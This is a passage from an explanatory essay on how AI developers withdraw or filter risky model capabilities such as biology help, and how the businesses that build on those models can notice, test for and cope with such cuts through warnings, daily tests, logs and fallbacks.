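- Students can ask Fable 5 about school biology, but a doctoral student working on a virus needs a laboratory that has approval. OpenAI's academic plan covers only US universities.
- Small firms may have no service agreement and no biosafety officer to vouch for them. A company the size of the software firm could spend weeks on an application that a drug company's legal department would finish in a day.
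- Researchers abroad have had to wait. Anthropic was still working with the US government in September to admit foreign organisations to Mythos 5.1.

In August, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists around the world. A virologist in São Paulo could apply for one, but a subscription doesn't remove the biology filter. Similarly, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* announced a free add-on for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, that connects its models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. People without approval can use the add-on but not the biology model.

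Verified access works best when the people who need the capability are few and can show a licence or proof of employment. It would do little for patients who want to understand their own prescriptions. Even for biologists, a developer should open the programme before withdrawing the capability, because researchers who lose a working tool for 12 weeks may have to halt a project. Universities and hospitals could speed up verification by vouching for their own staff and students, if the developer trusted their checks.

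### Telling users and hearing their objections

O'Brien and colleagues suggest telling safety-critical customers first, including the makers of mental health apps, and then other business customers. Individual subscribers may need only an email and a public announcement. All of these messages go to the developer's existing customers.

A warning in the API's response can reach further, because the response goes to whatever software sent the request, even through a reseller. A developer could therefore run a new classifier for a few weeks without blocking anything and add a warning to each response that it would have blocked. The software firm would learn before the cut that half its medicine checks were about to fail. However, attackers could use the warnings to study the filter, so the developer might limit the warnings to established accounts, or skip this step when the danger is urgent.

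Users also need a way to report mistakes. Anthropic announced in June that it was setting up a team to monitor key channels around the clock for reports of jailbreaks. It asked users to keep sending feedback about harmless requests that its biology filter blocks. Reports that the filter lets too much through should get the faster response, but a clinic that has lost its dose warnings has an urgent problem too. The clinic needs someone who can look at the blocked requests, answer by a stated deadline, and restore its access to the function in the meantime if the risk is low.

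Finally, the developer has to decide when to end or narrow the withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues want very strict standards for restoring a model that could cause a catastrophe, with outside auditors checking the repair. They also warn that contracts guaranteeing minimum uptime could push a company to restore a dangerous model too early, so these contracts need exceptions.

One example comes from the COVID-19 vaccine trials. When a participant fell ill, an independent safety board investigated and recommended whether to restart the trial, and regulators reviewed the recommendation. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. This process would be far too slow for a filter on an AI model's answers to medical questions, but it kept the company from deciding alone whether to resume.

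A partial withdrawal also needs a review to check whether the cut is still wider than the danger requires. Once the protests die down, the developer has little reason to narrow the cut quickly. It could announce a date, perhaps 60 days after the withdrawal, by which it will either narrow the cut or explain why it can't. The capability shouldn't return automatically on that date, because the danger may be as great as before.

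### What integrators can do

Integrators can reduce the damage without waiting for developers to improve. The simplest measure, which few programs in Kim's study took, is to keep the model's name in a settings file instead of scattering it through the code. The software firm could also list a separate model for each job, so that it could move the medicine checks without touching the summaries. But integrators would still need to know when to change the file, and the old name still works in a partial withdrawal, so they may not notice the change.

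The program should also make failures obvious. The intake tool could require the model to return either a list of risky combinations or an explicit statement that there are none, and treat anything else as a fault. It would then put a warning on the doctor's page and alert the firm. This would have caught the missing list in the clinic, but it can't detect when a weaker model misses the risks and returns the statement that there are none.

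Tests can catch some of those errors if they cover each ability the product relies on and run every day, even when the integrator hasn't changed its own code. Suppose the firm sends ten prescriptions with known dangerous combinations through the tool each morning. If a new filter blocks 30% of such requests independently, the chance that at least one test fails that morning is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If the filter blocks 2%, the chance is only about 18% on any one morning, so the change may go unnoticed for a week or more. Tests may never find a block that depends on wording that only real patients use.

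IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and any fallback for each request, and to repeat important analyses. With such a log, the firm could tell the clinic which patients' summaries came from the weaker model. But that warning would come only after the doctor had read them, and logs of medical requests are sensitive data.

The integrator should rehearse its fallback by switching the product from the main model to the backup for an afternoon. This shows whether the backup accepts the same requests and whether staff know what to do. A backup from the same developer may have the same filter, though, and one from a competitor may add a similar filter later.

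O'Brien and colleagues point out that a contract can require a backup without ensuring that it works. The developer may be legally protected, but if the integrator's untested fallback fails, the clinic is left without a working system.

### When an honest stop is better

Small integrators may not be able to afford backups. Suppose a tested second model costs the software firm $12,000 a year in fees and engineers' time, and losing the medicine warnings would cost it clinics worth $150,000. A backup that kept all those clinics would pay for itself only if the chance of a withdrawal were above 8% a year, and one that kept half of them would need a chance above 16%. A firm that expects such a withdrawal once in 20 years could reasonably decide against a backup.

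Requiring a fallback in the contract, as O'Brien and colleagues propose, puts the expense on the companies least able to bear it. A developer could take on some of it by keeping an older model available at the old price during the change, if that model doesn't pose the same danger. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that developers could insure one another against the cost of pulling a model, as shipowners do through mutual clubs. This would help integrators only if some of the payouts reached them.

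A poor fallback can also do more harm than none. In the earlier example, the clinic caught 90 of 100 dangerous combinations when the doctor knew that the tool had stopped giving warnings. If a weaker model kept giving warnings and the doctor went on trusting them, the clinic might catch only 80. O'Brien and colleagues concede that in some areas, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, fallbacks may be riskier than limiting the AI's role from the start.

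A firm that can't test its backup against real cases should therefore switch the function off and make that obvious. At the clinic, the doctor would still get the summary, with a note at the top that the medicine check is off and the prescriptions need checking by hand.
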